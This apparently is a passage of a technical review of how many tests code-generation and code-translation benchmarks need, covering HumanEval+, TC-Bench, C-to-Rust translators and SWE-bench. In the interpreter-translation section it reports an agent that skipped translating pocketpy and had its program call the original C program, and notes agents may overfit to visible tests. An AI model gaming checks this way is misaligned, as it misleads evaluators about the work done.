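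The experiments used three kinds of requirement for a smaller test suite. It had to execute all the same branches of the reference solution as the full suite, catch all the same planted bugs, or catch all the same wrong programs written by language models.

Liu and colleagues scored each model on tests selected using only the other models' wrong programs. Tests selected to catch GPT-4's wrong programs, for example, would catch them by design, so scoring GPT-4 on those tests would be unfair.

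| Tests | Mean tests per problem | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | StarCoder | Extra wrong programs caught, all 19 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% | 34.1% | – |
| Original plus tests for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% | 32.9% | 19 |
| Original plus tests for planted bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% | 32.9% | 26 |
| Original plus tests for other models' wrong programs | about 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% | 29.3% | 95 |
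| All of the above | about 16 | 78.0% | 65.2% | 29.3% | 96 |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764 | 76.2% | 63.4% | 29.3% | 105 |

The last column, calculated from the scores of all 19 models in the experiment, counts programs that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. (The paper's tables disagree by one program for each of two small models, which barely affects the totals.)

Liu and colleagues found that about four extra tests per problem, chosen based on other models' mistakes, caught 90% of the wrong programs that the full suite caught. The other 750 or so tests per problem caught only ten more programs. However, the researchers chose those four tests from hundreds, so they had to build the full suite first.

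Choosing tests by the planted bugs they catch worked better than choosing them by coverage for the two strongest models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but not for the other 17. For GPT-4 and ChatGPT, tests chosen by planted bugs caught 15 of the 36 extra wrong programs, while almost the same number of tests chosen by coverage caught 7. For the other models, tests chosen by planted bugs caught 11 of 69 and tests chosen by coverage caught 12. This may be because strong models' wrong programs are often nearly right, much like a correct solution with one small bug planted in it.

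Liu and colleagues released a short version of the benchmark, HumanEval+-mini, that combines all three requirements. It averages 16.1 tests per problem, ranging from 5 to 110.

### Why coverage added so little

HumanEval's original tests already executed nearly every branch of the reference solutions. Adding fewer than two tests per problem matched the branch coverage of the full suite, so no more were needed to meet the coverage requirement.

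In problem 58, for example, a reference solution that loops through both lists, collects the common elements and sorts them executes the same branches whether those elements are 2, 3 and 4 or 1, 6 and 8. Only the second set exposes ChatGPT's bug, but a coverage-based method can't distinguish the two tests.

Coverage is more informative when tests leave much of the code unexecuted, as they do in many translated projects.

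### The dispute over coverage and size

Software-testing researchers have long argued about whether higher coverage makes a test suite better or simply rises with the number of tests. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tried to separate the two by drawing random suites of fixed sizes from the developers' own tests for five Java projects. The sizes ranged from 3 tests up to 3,000 where a project had that many. They drew 1,000 suites at each size, 31,000 in all, and measured each suite's coverage and the share of planted bugs it caught.

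Suites with higher coverage caught noticeably more bugs when size was ignored, but the correlation was much weaker among suites of the same size. A 2021 post of the same name on It Will Never Work in Theory, a site about software-engineering research, concludes that the number of tests has most of the predictive value.

Another 2014 study, by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, seemed to show the opposite. It compared the complete test suites of 250 Java projects and found that coverage strongly predicted how many planted bugs a suite caught. Adding the number of tests to the prediction didn't improve it.

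Gopinath and Holmes later worked together on a paper that tries to resolve the conflict. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that comparing random suites of a fixed size is a mistake, for several reasons:

- Developers don't write tests by aiming for a number and choosing at random. They try to exercise a feature or expose a bug, and the number of tests follows from that.
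- Adding tests tends to raise coverage, and raising coverage usually takes more tests. Holding one fixed therefore weakens the other's correlation with bug detection, even if both matter.
- When a study asks whether a suite catches one particular bug, nearly every suite of a given size may catch it, which leaves little variation to explain. In one example, 23 of 6,068 tests detect the bug, and a random tenth of the tests includes at least one of them 91% of the time. Even a perfect measure of suite quality could then have a correlation of only about 0.56 with detection.

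The last objection applies to a later study of real bugs that used a similar design, but not directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many planted bugs that each suite caught. The first objection is also weaker for benchmarks than for ordinary software, because people who build benchmarks often do choose the number of tests, as with PROBE's limit of ten per problem.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues ran their own experiment on 231 real bugs in Java projects. They built some test suites by going through the developers' tests in random order and keeping a test only if it raised coverage. They built others by keeping a test only if it caught a planted bug that the suite had not yet caught. They then compared both kinds with random suites of the same size.

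Until coverage stopped rising, choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by planted bugs, and both beat random choice. Planted bugs remained useful after that point, and using coverage first and then planted bugs worked best. When suites that had detected a real bug were cut down, most of those based on planted bugs still detected it, but those based on coverage often didn't.

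This fits Liu and colleagues' results well. HumanEval's original tests already achieved most of the possible coverage, so the extra tests had to come from a source other than coverage.

### Good and bad suites of three tests

In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of tests at three. They mainly studied whether better tests in a prompt lead models to write better code, but they also measured how many wrong programs the tests caught.

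One experiment used 180 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each problem, it ran different combinations of three tests, all of similar total length, on a set of wrong programs. It then took the combination that caught the most wrong programs, the one that caught the fewest, and a random one, and ran all three on a separate set of wrong programs with different kinds of bugs.

| Three tests per problem | Wrong programs caught |
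|---|---|
| Best combination | 92.3% |
| Random combination | 91.3% |
| Worst combination | 62.0% |

Size can't explain the 30-point gap between the best and worst test suites. But careful selection beat random selection by only 1.0 point (95% interval −1.5 to 3.5).

That result probably understates the value of careful selection. A wrong program entered the experiment only if it failed at least one of the problem's original public examples, which mostly excluded the bugs that weak benchmarks miss. Also, all but 4 of the 1,236 programs in the separate set contained planted bugs rather than mistakes by models. The choice of tests made a large difference in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which included bugs that are harder to catch.

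### How many tests separate the known errors

Luo and colleagues approached the question with linear algebra when they built TC-Bench, their collection of varied wrong contest programs. They recorded the results for each problem in a matrix with one row per wrong program and one column per test, where 1 means that the program fails the test and 0 means that it passes. This is their small example:

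| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column is a sum of multiples of the others. Here the column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so the rank is 3.

Tests 1, 2 and 4 therefore contain all the information in the table. If two programs get the same results on these three tests, they must also get the same result on test 3. A program that passes all three must also pass test 3, since 0 + 0 = 0. The same argument applies to any such matrix, so the number of tests needed to catch all the known wrong programs and distinguish their patterns of failure is never more than the rank.

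Fewer tests can be enough if the aim is only to catch the incorrect programs. Tests 3 and 4 catch all four programs here, although they don't distinguish program A from program B. That distinction is unnecessary for a benchmark that only reports pass or fail.

The difference between the rank and the number of tests needed to catch every wrong program can be larger on real problems. In one TC-Bench problem, a program must report the smallest and largest values in a window as it slides along a list. Luo and colleagues reduced the 96 wrong programs for this problem to eight, each of which fails a different set of the ten tests. One program reserved too little memory for its queue, and another reported each answer before including the newest number. The rank is 8, but four of the ten tests are enough to catch all eight programs.

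TC-Bench has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems. Since Luo and colleagues kept as many programs for each problem as its rank, the average rank is about 10.7. That is close to the number of tests in HumanEval, though those tests were written without a matrix of wrong programs to choose from. Luo and colleagues also removed problems with a rank below 5 and programs that failed more than 80% of the tests. Without this filtering, the average would be somewhat different.

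### What happens with more tests than the rank

Luo and colleagues then had language models write tests using five methods, and varied the number of tests from one to five times each problem's rank. The share of wrong programs caught rose most between one and two times the rank. It generally leveled off between three and five times the rank, or very roughly 30 to 50 tests per problem.

The ranking of the methods almost never changed as the number of tests grew. In the method used by LiveCodeBench, the model writes programs that generate random inputs and edge cases, and a known correct solution supplies the outputs. With the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, this method caught 58% of the wrong programs in the main experiment, compared with 19% when the model wrote inputs and outputs directly.

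Part of that gap comes from the number of usable tests. Luo and colleagues counted only valid tests, and about 60% of the LiveCodeBench method's tests were valid, compared with 23% for direct writing. But validity can't be the only factor, because the method used for HardTests produced a larger share of valid tests (67%) and caught fewer wrong programs (44%).

These results rank ways of writing tests. They don't show whether a ranking of code-writing models would also stay the same if the number of tests changed.

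### New models make new errors

Luo and colleagues' claim that test 3 in their example adds no new diagnostic information holds only for programs A to D. A new program could fail test 3 and pass the other three tests. For instance, test 3 might be a long input that combines the difficulties of tests 1 and 2, and a slow program might time out only on that test. A suite without test 3 would accept that program. Adding the program to the matrix would raise the rank to 4.

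The rule that test 3 equals test 1 plus test 2 can't hold for all programs, because a program that failed both tests 1 and 2 would need a 2 in the third column, where only 0 and 1 are possible.

How well tests based on earlier models' mistakes work on a new model depends on how often it makes mistakes that the earlier ones didn't. The HumanEval+ experiment gives a rough estimate, because it treated each model in turn as new. Tests based on the other models' mistakes missed 10 of the 105 extra wrong programs. They missed 7 of the 36 from GPT-4 and ChatGPT (19%) and 3 of the 69 from the remaining models (4%).

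So a reduced suite is probably least reliable for models stronger than those used to build it, as new models usually are. The numbers are small, but they are a good reason to keep the full suite and use the reduced one for quick checks. Keeping the full suite also lets researchers rebuild the reduced one as new models make new mistakes.

### When to stop adding tests

Some recent studies suggest that a few tests are enough. *MIST-RL* (2026) used a model to write 20 tests for each HumanEval+ problem, and the first five typically reached over 85% of the mutation score of all 20. About 60% of the later checks covered logic in which earlier tests had already caught every planted bug.

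*Ockhamareto* (2026) reports similar results for 100 functions. The gains typically levelled off after three or four tests, but some functions benefited from ten or more. Neither a function's length nor its complexity predicted how many tests it needed, so a benchmark that gives every problem the same number will probably test some too little and others more than necessary.

Both studies measured success by whether tests caught planted bugs, which makes their numbers too optimistic for benchmarks. In the HumanEval+ experiment, tests that caught every planted bug the full suite caught still missed 79 of the 105 extra wrong programs. So a mutation score can level off long before a suite catches most of the mistakes models make.

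Extra tests can also reject correct solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes adding generated tests to a sample of 300 problems. The mean false-pass rate fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, and the number of problems with a rate above 5% fell from 81 to 27. But on 134 of the 257 problems that received new tests, fewer of the known correct solutions passed. Some of those solutions may have had hidden bugs, but when a problem's tests rejected too many of them, the researchers treated the tests as faulty and removed the problem.

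Each new test could be faulty and reject a correct program. If the chance that a new test catches a new bug keeps falling while the chance that it is faulty stays the same, at some point adding another unchecked test does more harm than good.

### Removing scoring tests at random

Literature searches found no study that removes a benchmark's tests at random, rescores the same programs with the remaining tests, and reports how the models' ranking changes. This would be the most direct way to find out how many tests are needed to rank models.

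The closest experiments removed tests for other purposes. The experiments in *ACES* (2026) removed some of the tests that help select one of a model's many attempts at a problem. *Top Pass* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2024) removed tests so that more wrong programs would count as correct in the data used to train a program-ranking model. These experiments don't show how many tests a benchmark needs to rank models.

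The HumanEval+ reduction experiment comes closer, although its tests were not random. Of the 171 pairs among its 19 models, only three changed order between the original tests and the full suite, and all three were pairs of weak models separated by one or two problems. The suites of about 14 tests based on other models' mistakes reproduced all three changes, while those based on coverage or planted bugs produced none.

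But most of these models' scores were far apart to begin with, and Phind-CodeLlama, which overtook ChatGPT in the main study, was not among them. A better experiment would use models with similar scores.

It wouldn't require any new programs, because Liu and colleagues released their tests and the models' code. It wouldn't even require random draws to find the average score at each size. If a wrong program fails K of a problem's N tests, a random suite of n tests accepts it with probability

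C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

which is the same kind of calculation as in pass@k. For example, a program that fails 8 of 764 tests would pass a random suite of 10 tests 90% of the time and one of 100 tests 32% of the time. Averaging these probabilities over a model's programs, with correct programs counted as 1, gives its expected score for any number of tests. Random draws would still help to show how often two models change places.

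The result would depend heavily on how many bugs only one test can catch. In the data that Chen, Gopinath and colleagues analysed, about 30% of the 231 real bugs were each detected by only one test, even after other researchers had added automatically generated tests to the developers' own. A random half of the tests would miss each of those bugs half the time. Half of the 231 bugs were each detected by at least five tests, and a random half of the tests would miss any one of those bugs at most about 3% of the time.

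## Re-testing translated programs against their originals

Translated programs are easier to re-test than HumanEval solutions, because the original program gives the correct output for any input on which its behaviour is defined. Anyone with both programs can run thousands of new tests, even after the translator's developers have published their score. With HumanEval, whoever adds a test has to work out the correct output and can get it wrong, as the benchmark's faulty reference solutions show.

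### Where the original can't supply an answer

The exception matters most for C. The C standard does not define the result of certain operations, such as reading past the end of an array. A program that performs one has "undefined behaviour", and the standard allows it to do anything.

Suppose a C function multiplies two 32-bit integers, and a tester calls it with 100,000 and 100,000. The product doesn't fit in 32 bits. If the integers are unsigned (never negative), the C standard requires the result to wrap around to 1,410,065,408, so a translation that crashes is wrong. If they are signed, the overflow is undefined behavior. The C program may well print 1,410,065,408 anyway, but it isn't required to, so the tester can't count a crash in the translation as an error.

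The original can also have ordinary bugs. Computational accuracy treats the original as correct by definition, so a translation that fixes a bug counts as wrong.

### From ten inputs per function to fuzzers and verifiers

TransCoder's 2020 test set, which has ten inputs per function, became a standard benchmark for code translation. In *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that only 568 of its 948 functions had tests in at least one language, and that many of GPT-3.5's failures were not caused by the model. Four of the researchers checked the data by hand and found 252 errors, 132 of them in the Python part.

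Some of the errors were in the test scripts, and others were differences between the two languages' solutions to the same exercise. Because TransCoder's tests used the target-language solution as the oracle, such a difference could make a faithful translation fail. Comparing the translation's output with that of its source program would have avoided this.

Much of the later work translates C into Rust, whose compiler rules out many of the memory errors that make C programs insecure. Hassnain's *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) surveys 34 systems that use language models for this. Their checks are more ambitious than TransCoder's. FLOURINE (2024) uses fuzzing to compare the original and translated programs' outputs on many inputs. VERT (2024) adds a bounded model checker, which tries to prove that the two programs agree on every input up to some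 limit. RustAssure uses symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and works out what each program would do with them.

Of these 34 systems, 25 also use tests to repair their translations. If a test fails, the model receives the result and tries again. Only six of the 25 have reported results on inputs that weren't used for repair. Among all 34, only Heimdall's check is reported to have been tried on translations known to be wrong.

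### Eleven translators, all with defects

Hassnain re-tested all eleven systems that had released runnable versions of both the original C and their own Rust translations. Every one had released defective translations.

Fixed scripts generated nearly all the inputs without a language model. For a function that takes integers, the scripts used the ends of the range, powers of two and their neighbours, and some values in between. For a command-line program, they used each option alone and in pairs on a fixed collection of files, including an empty file. The re-test compared everything the two programs produced, including return values, printed text, exit codes and files. Only wrong outputs and crashes counted as defects, and if a translation failed on many inputs for the same reason, that counted as one defect.

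The re-test excluded any input on which the C program showed signs of undefined behaviour. For each input kept, the program had to run cleanly with two different compilers under sanitizers, tools that detect memory errors and undefined operations. It also had to give the same results at three optimisation levels and with characters treated as signed or unsigned numbers, because changing such settings often changes the output of a program that relies on undefined behaviour.

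This rule is so strict that it excluded a crash in one system's Rust version of `uniq`, which removes repeated lines from a file. The crash didn't count in the re-test because the C original adds zero to a null pointer on every input it reads, which the 2017 C standard leaves undefined. The sanitizers missed a few cases, including a program that read leftover memory, and Hassnain excluded those by hand.

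Of 180 candidate defects, 160 remained, spread over 126 translations. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of those translations. The table covers the seven systems whose checks accepted defective translations, plus FLOURINE. The last column shows how many planted bugs the re-test caught.

| System | Its own check | Translations re-tested | Defective | Defective but accepted | Planted bugs caught |
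|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | Fuzzer, bounded model checker | 305 | 48 | 48 | At least 60–78% |
| FLOURINE | Fuzzer | 286 | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| ACTOR | Hidden benchmark tests | 149 | 36 | 26 | At least 42% |
| AdaTrans | Example tests, fuzzer | 100 | 9 | 1 | At least 75% |
| RustMap | Functional tests, log comparison | 94 | 14 | 1 | – |
| SACTOR | Whole-program tests | 34 | 5 | 5 | At most 63% |
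| His2Trans | Library tests | 8 | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| C2SaferRust | Whole-program tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% |

The other three systems, Syzygy, PtrTrans and RustAssure, had one defective translation each and no recorded verdict on it.

Of the 160 defects, 93 were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In another 12, the Rust translation matched a bug fix or a stored answer instead of the original C program. Some of those translations may be better than the originals, but may not be better for a company whose other software depends on the old behaviour.

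The table implies that at least about 19% of the translations ACTOR accepted were defective. ACTOR rejected ten of its 36 defective translations, so it accepted 26 defective ones and at most 139 of the 149 overall. But 14 of the 26 differ from the C originals only in how they read numbers. For example, C's usual functions accept a number with a space in front of it, while Rust's standard function rejects it. If those 14 are not counted as defects, the minimum falls to about 9%.

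### A proof that compared nothing

VERT's translation of a function for hexagonal numbers shows how a very obvious bug can pass. The C function returns n(2n − 1). The Rust version adds up a series instead:

```
for i in 1..=n {
    result += i * 2 - 1;
}
```

This adds the first n odd numbers, which gives n².

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 276 |
| Rust | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 144 |

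The translation is wrong for every n ≥ 2, so a single test with almost any number would catch the error. Yet it is marked in VERT's records as having passed both the fuzzer and the bounded model checker.

The model checker is supposed to run both versions and then check an assertion that their results are equal. In VERT's released code, it runs the Rust translation with the fixed value 12, then lets n be 0 or 1 for a copy of the C function, and never reaches the assertion. A model checker reports success if it finds no way to violate the assertion, so it reports success when the program never reaches it. Hassnain found that none of VERT's 90 recorded passes from this check had reached the assertion. Even if the check had reached it, trying only 0 and 1 would have missed this bug, because the two formulas agree on both values.

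The released fuzzing command was no better, because it only replays saved inputs and this function had none. Only 2 of VERT's 506 benchmark programs came with saved inputs.

VERT's developers may have run their fuzzer properly and then released the wrong command, since their records don't show which mode they used. Even proper fuzzing wouldn't have fully solved the problem. When Hassnain fuzzed 36 of the defective functions for 30 seconds each, the fuzzer reported a failure in 24, but only 6 of these were real differences on inputs where the C is defined. A fuzzer that ignores undefined behaviour can also reject correct translations.

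### How the other checks missed their bugs

For 81 of the 86 defective translations that passed, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. VERT's faulty commands account for 48 of the 81. Without VERT, the count is 33 out of 38.

His2Trans translated a library that has a function for appending the first few characters of a string. The Rust version ignores the requested number of characters, so asking for one character of "hello" appends the whole word. None of His2Trans's own 14 tests for the library called this function. The library's original developers had written a test for it, which fails on the Rust version.

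Syzygy reports that its translated compression program passed a million random tests, with inputs from 10 to 10 million characters long. But when the input is an empty file, the translation produces no output, while the original C program produces a short output.

In three cases, the check ran an exposing input but looked at only part of the result:

- C2SaferRust's version of `head`, which prints the start of a file, lost 4,095 bytes of the file in its own test. The test sent the output to a device that is always full and checked only the exit status and error message.
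- RustMap's version of the compression program bzip2 puts 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file, which the ordinary program refuses to decompress. RustMap's check ran the output through a file-recovery tool first.
- One of SACTOR's tests printed that it had failed but ended with the exit code for success, and SACTOR read only the exit code.

FLOURINE had the opposite problem. Its fuzzer rejected all six defective translations, but the developers released the rejected first attempts instead of the versions that had passed. This mix-up affects 20 of the 286 files. In one of them, a Rust function that should pack four bytes into a single number adds them instead, so 24, 211, 56 and 46 give 337 rather than 775,475,992.

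### What the re-test could have missed

Hassnain also measured the re-test's own mutation score, which ranged from 20% for C2SaferRust to 91% for PtrTrans.

The 20% detection rate is mostly due to low test coverage. Of the 935 undetected planted bugs that might have changed a program's behavior, 619 were in code that no input had executed. The re-test therefore probably missed many real defects in C2SaferRust's programs, even though it found defects in three of the four. Dividing the number of defects found by 0.2 would not give a reliable estimate of the true total, because a translator's mistakes may not resemble planted bugs.

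The count of 160 could also be slightly too high. A language model sorted the differences into defects, and when a researcher independently labelled 12 cases, the researcher and the model disagreed on whether 2 should count. Some exclusion rules were also added after the cases they exclude were found, though those rules removed only three candidates. These decisions might change the total by a few, but the finding that every system released defective code would still hold, because each counted defect has an input that exposes it.

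The eleven systems shouldn't be ranked from this table, because they translated different programs, from ten-line functions to whole utilities, and the re-test was far better at finding bugs in some than in others. The table also provides no direct evidence about the other 23 systems, which nobody could re-test this way.

### Scientific programs on new inputs

In *Kaizen*, Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026) re-tested scientific programs that language models had translated from CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors, to OpenMP, which works on hardware from many manufacturers. Parallel programs may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so the comparison has to allow small differences between the original's output and the translation's.

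One of the programs simulates neurons. After a neuron fires, it has to rest before it can fire again, and one line of the program counts down the resting time. The researchers had inserted unused variables just above this line to see whether harmless changes would confuse a model. One model's translation removed the necessary line along with the unused variables.

| Source of the input | Neurons | Time steps | Translation |
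|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10,000 | 10 | Passed |
| Developers | 100,000 | 10 | Passed |
| Developers | 500,000 | 50 | Passed |
| Generated | 1,280 | 1 | Failed |
| Generated | 409,600 | 200 | Failed |

Ludwig and colleagues explain that the bug shows only if the random starting state puts neurons into their resting period and the simulation runs long enough for the error to appear in the output. Small size alone doesn't explain why the developers' tests missed it. One of those tests had more neurons than either of the inputs that failed, and the smallest input of all exposed the bug in a single step.

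Researchers compared how often translations of 16 programs compiled with how often they were correct on every generated input. For a program that estimates values between measured points on a map, translations from two models each compiled 99% of the time, but only 47% of one model's translations were correct, compared with 100% of the other's. For an image-recognition routine, one model's translations compiled 94% of the time, but none were correct.

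Some of the zeros are less convincing. One model's 393 translations of the neuron program all compiled, but none were counted as correct. However, the original CUDA program also failed on some of the generated inputs, including some that the translations passed, so some of the 393 may be correct.

The study doesn't report how many translations passed the developers' inputs, so it shows that those inputs can miss a serious bug, but not how much relying on them would have inflated the scores overall.

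### Translated interpreters on unseen tests

A translator that repairs its program until the tests pass will score 100% on those tests if it finishes. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) built such a translator from Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. They used it to translate six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language, such as JavaScript. Each interpreter had between 6,000 and 23,000 lines of C, and all six translations passed every test the agents had been given.

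The researchers then wrote tests that the agents had never seen, spending 10 to 20 hours on each interpreter. They wrote about ten small programs by hand, used a coding agent to produce more, and ran them all on the original C interpreter to confirm the correct outputs. The translations passed between 61.6% and 91.8% of these tests.

The tests given to the agents were not especially weak, since they executed between 74% and 88% of the lines of the C programs. Some of the gap may come from the agents fitting their code to those tests, and some from the new tests using features the old ones didn't. Setting aside a random part of the original tests before translation would have separated these two causes.

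The unseen tests also showed a difference between two ways of translating that Wang and colleagues compared. The full system strips an interpreter down to a minimal version, translates that, and then restores the features step by step. In the other approach, the same agents translate everything at once.

| Interpreter | Given tests: step by step | Given tests: all at once | Unseen tests: step by step | Unseen tests: all at once |
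|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 100% | 100% | 91.8% | 85.6% |
| awk | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 71.9% |
| gnu-bc | 100% | 99% | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| mujs | 100% | 100% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| picoc | 100% | 99% | 69.5% | 49.0% |

Anyone who looked only at the given tests would conclude that the two methods were equally good. (On the sixth interpreter, pocketpy, the all-at-once method never produced a working translation.)

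Even the unseen tests may understate the difference. Mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, also has a large official test suite. Of the 9,853 official tests that the original C program passes, the step-by-step translation passed 83.9% and the all-at-once translation 35.9%, a gap of 48 points, compared with 9 on the researchers' own tests. Each figure comes from a single run, because a translation cost hundreds of dollars or more, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But the step-by-step method did better on all five interpreters.

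Comparing a translation's outputs with the original's can't catch every problem. In one failed attempt at pocketpy, an agent skipped the translation and had its program call the original C program instead. Such a program produces the same output as the original on every input, so catching it requires inspecting the code or what it runs.

### Tests that help the translator

Several studies vary the number of tests a translator receives but keep the scoring tests the same, so their results are not evidence about how the choice of scoring tests affects scores.

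Yang and colleagues put automatically generated tests into the prompt to show the model what the program should do. When GPT-3.5 translated Python to Java, its score rose from 74.9% with no tests to 79.7% with three, then fell to 76.4% with five. They suggest that the extra tests distracted the model.

In *Bootstrapping Code Translation with Weighted Multilanguage Exploration*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model by rewarding it for every translation that passed its tests, with about eight tests per training problem. Halving the tests left the model's average score at 74.7%, and cutting them to a quarter lowered it to 72.7%.

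These numbers show how many tests are useful in a prompt or in training, but not how many wrong translations pass the scoring tests. That figure could be 1% or 20% in either study without changing the comparison much.

Yang and colleagues found some false passes by accident. Their system repairs any translation that fails its generated tests, and in a few settings an extra round of repairs slightly lowered the score. They checked the programs responsible, which turned out to have been wrong all along. These programs had passed the scoring tests but failed the generated ones, and the attempted repairs then broke them further, so that they failed the scoring tests too.

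### When more tests raise the score

For a fixed set of programs, adding tests to a benchmark like HumanEval can only lower the score. In large translated projects, adding tests can raise the score, because the existing tests may never run much of the code.

*AlphaTrans* is an example. Ibrahimzada, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaTrans*, translated ten Java projects into Python, one method at a time. To check a method, they put its Python version into the otherwise unchanged Java project and ran the project's own tests. This way a mistake in one method can't spoil the result for another. Of the 4,654 methods:

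- 24.5% passed.
- 16.2% failed a test.
- 15.8% were impossible to check, because the software that connects the two languages couldn't handle them.
- 43.4% were in code that no test executed.

The success rate could be reported as 24.5% of all methods, 43.3% of those the tests executed, or 60% of those the researchers managed to check. All three figures are correct, but the first counts untested methods as failures.

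Measuring the success rate over all methods or only over executed ones can change how projects rank. The tests for Commons FileUpload, which handles file uploads to websites, execute only 13% of its methods. Its success rate is 8.9% over all methods, which places it eighth of the ten projects. Over executed methods the rate is 68%, which places it second, although that figure is based on just 25 methods. The choice also affects comparisons between models. Switching from DeepSeek-Coder to GPT-4o raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points over all methods and by 5.9 over executed ones.

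Adding tests can move the two rates in opposite directions. Suppose a project has 100 methods. The tests execute 50 of them, and 30 pass. New tests execute 20 more methods, of which 10 pass, and reveal bugs in 3 of the 30 that had passed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Methods executed | 50 | 70 |
| Methods that pass | 30 | 37 |
| Success rate over all methods | 30% | 37% |
| Success rate over executed methods | 60% | 53% |

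Both columns describe the same translation. The new tests found three more bugs in methods that had seemed correct, but one of the two rates still went up.

Ibrahimzada and colleagues saw such a rise when they generated extra tests with the tool EvoSuite. They report that the developers' tests executed 56.57% of methods and the generated ones 66.87%. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the first is a percentage of all methods across the ten projects, while the second is the average of the projects' percentages. Calculated the first way, the figure for the generated tests is about 64%. Together, the two sets of tests must have executed at least 69% of methods.

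EvoSuite didn't work with the software that runs Python methods inside a Java project, so the researchers translated the generated tests into Python and ran them on the complete Python version. This check is much harsher, because a mistake in any method can break every test that uses it. Only 2.9% of methods passed all the developers' tests that reached them. Another 2.1%, which the developers' tests had never executed, passed the generated tests, for a total of 5.0%.

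Part of the increase came from easier tests. A generated test ran about 11 methods on average, compared with 22 for the developers' tests, even after the researchers had split those into smaller pieces. Running fewer methods made a generated test less likely to hit a bug in a method other than the one being tested. Some of the generated tests also didn't check any result, so a method could pass them just by not crashing.

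## Experiments that add tests to benchmarks of repository fixes

A bug fix should change one part of a program's behaviour and leave the rest alone, whereas a translation should preserve all of it. Checking a fix therefore takes two kinds of test, one for the behaviour that should change and one for the behaviour that should stay the same.

SWE-bench, the most widely used benchmark of this sort, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task provides an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed with the project, and a copy of the code from before the developers addressed the issue. The system being tested is usually an agent, a language model with software that lets it search files and run commands. It produces a patch, a set of changes to the code.

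*Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) explains that a patch must pass all of the benchmark's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in place, so they check that the patch solves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The pass-to-pass tests usually far outnumber the fail-to-pass tests, but most never run the code that the fix changes.

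Two smaller versions have their own leaderboards. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500, chosen after OpenAI had 93 developers screen tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. By September 2025, Verified's leaderboard had 133 entries, more than half of them from companies, according to Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*

### Why tests for one fix miss bugs in another

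Developers write fail-to-pass tests to check their own fix, so the tests can miss mistakes that a different fix makes. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. Resolving the issue required changing the output format of `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, has to undo the escaping before it turns web addresses into links. The developers updated both functions but tested only the output of `escape()`. An agent called TRAE updated only `escape()`, and its patch passed even though `urlize()` still expected the old format.

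SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks a feature whose tests are in another file.

A second Django task shows how a patch can pass a sensible test and still be wrong. The "Save as new" button on Django's admin pages creates a copy of the record on the screen. The old code showed the button to users who had permission to change records. Copying a record adds a new one, so the developers made the button depend on permission to add records instead. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch from another agent, Moatless Tools with Claude 4 Sonnet, that required both permissions and so hid the button from users who could add records but not change them.

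| User may | Old code | Developers' fix | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add and change records | Button shown | Shown | Shown |
| Only change records | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |
| Only add records | Hidden | Shown | Hidden |
| Do neither | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

The old code and the developers' fix differ in only two rows, so a fail-to-pass test has to use one of them. It can't be the third row, because the original tests never check that the button appears for someone who can't change records. The test must therefore use the row for the user who can only change records, and the agent's patch handles that user correctly. One extra test, with a user who can add and view records but not change them, exposes the mistake.

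### Comparing accepted patches with the developers' fixes

The first large check of SWE-bench Verified's tests covered 877 accepted patches from the agents CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran every test file in each project, not only those the developers had changed. They ignored tests of coding style and re-ran the others to remove unreliable ones. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' fix passed. The agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 points.

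This check uses only the tests the developers already had. To look for further mistakes, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which applies differential testing to patches. It shows a language model the developers' fix and the agent's patch and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It focuses on functions that run the changed code and that the developers' own tests call directly, because developers usually have clear expectations of how those should behave.

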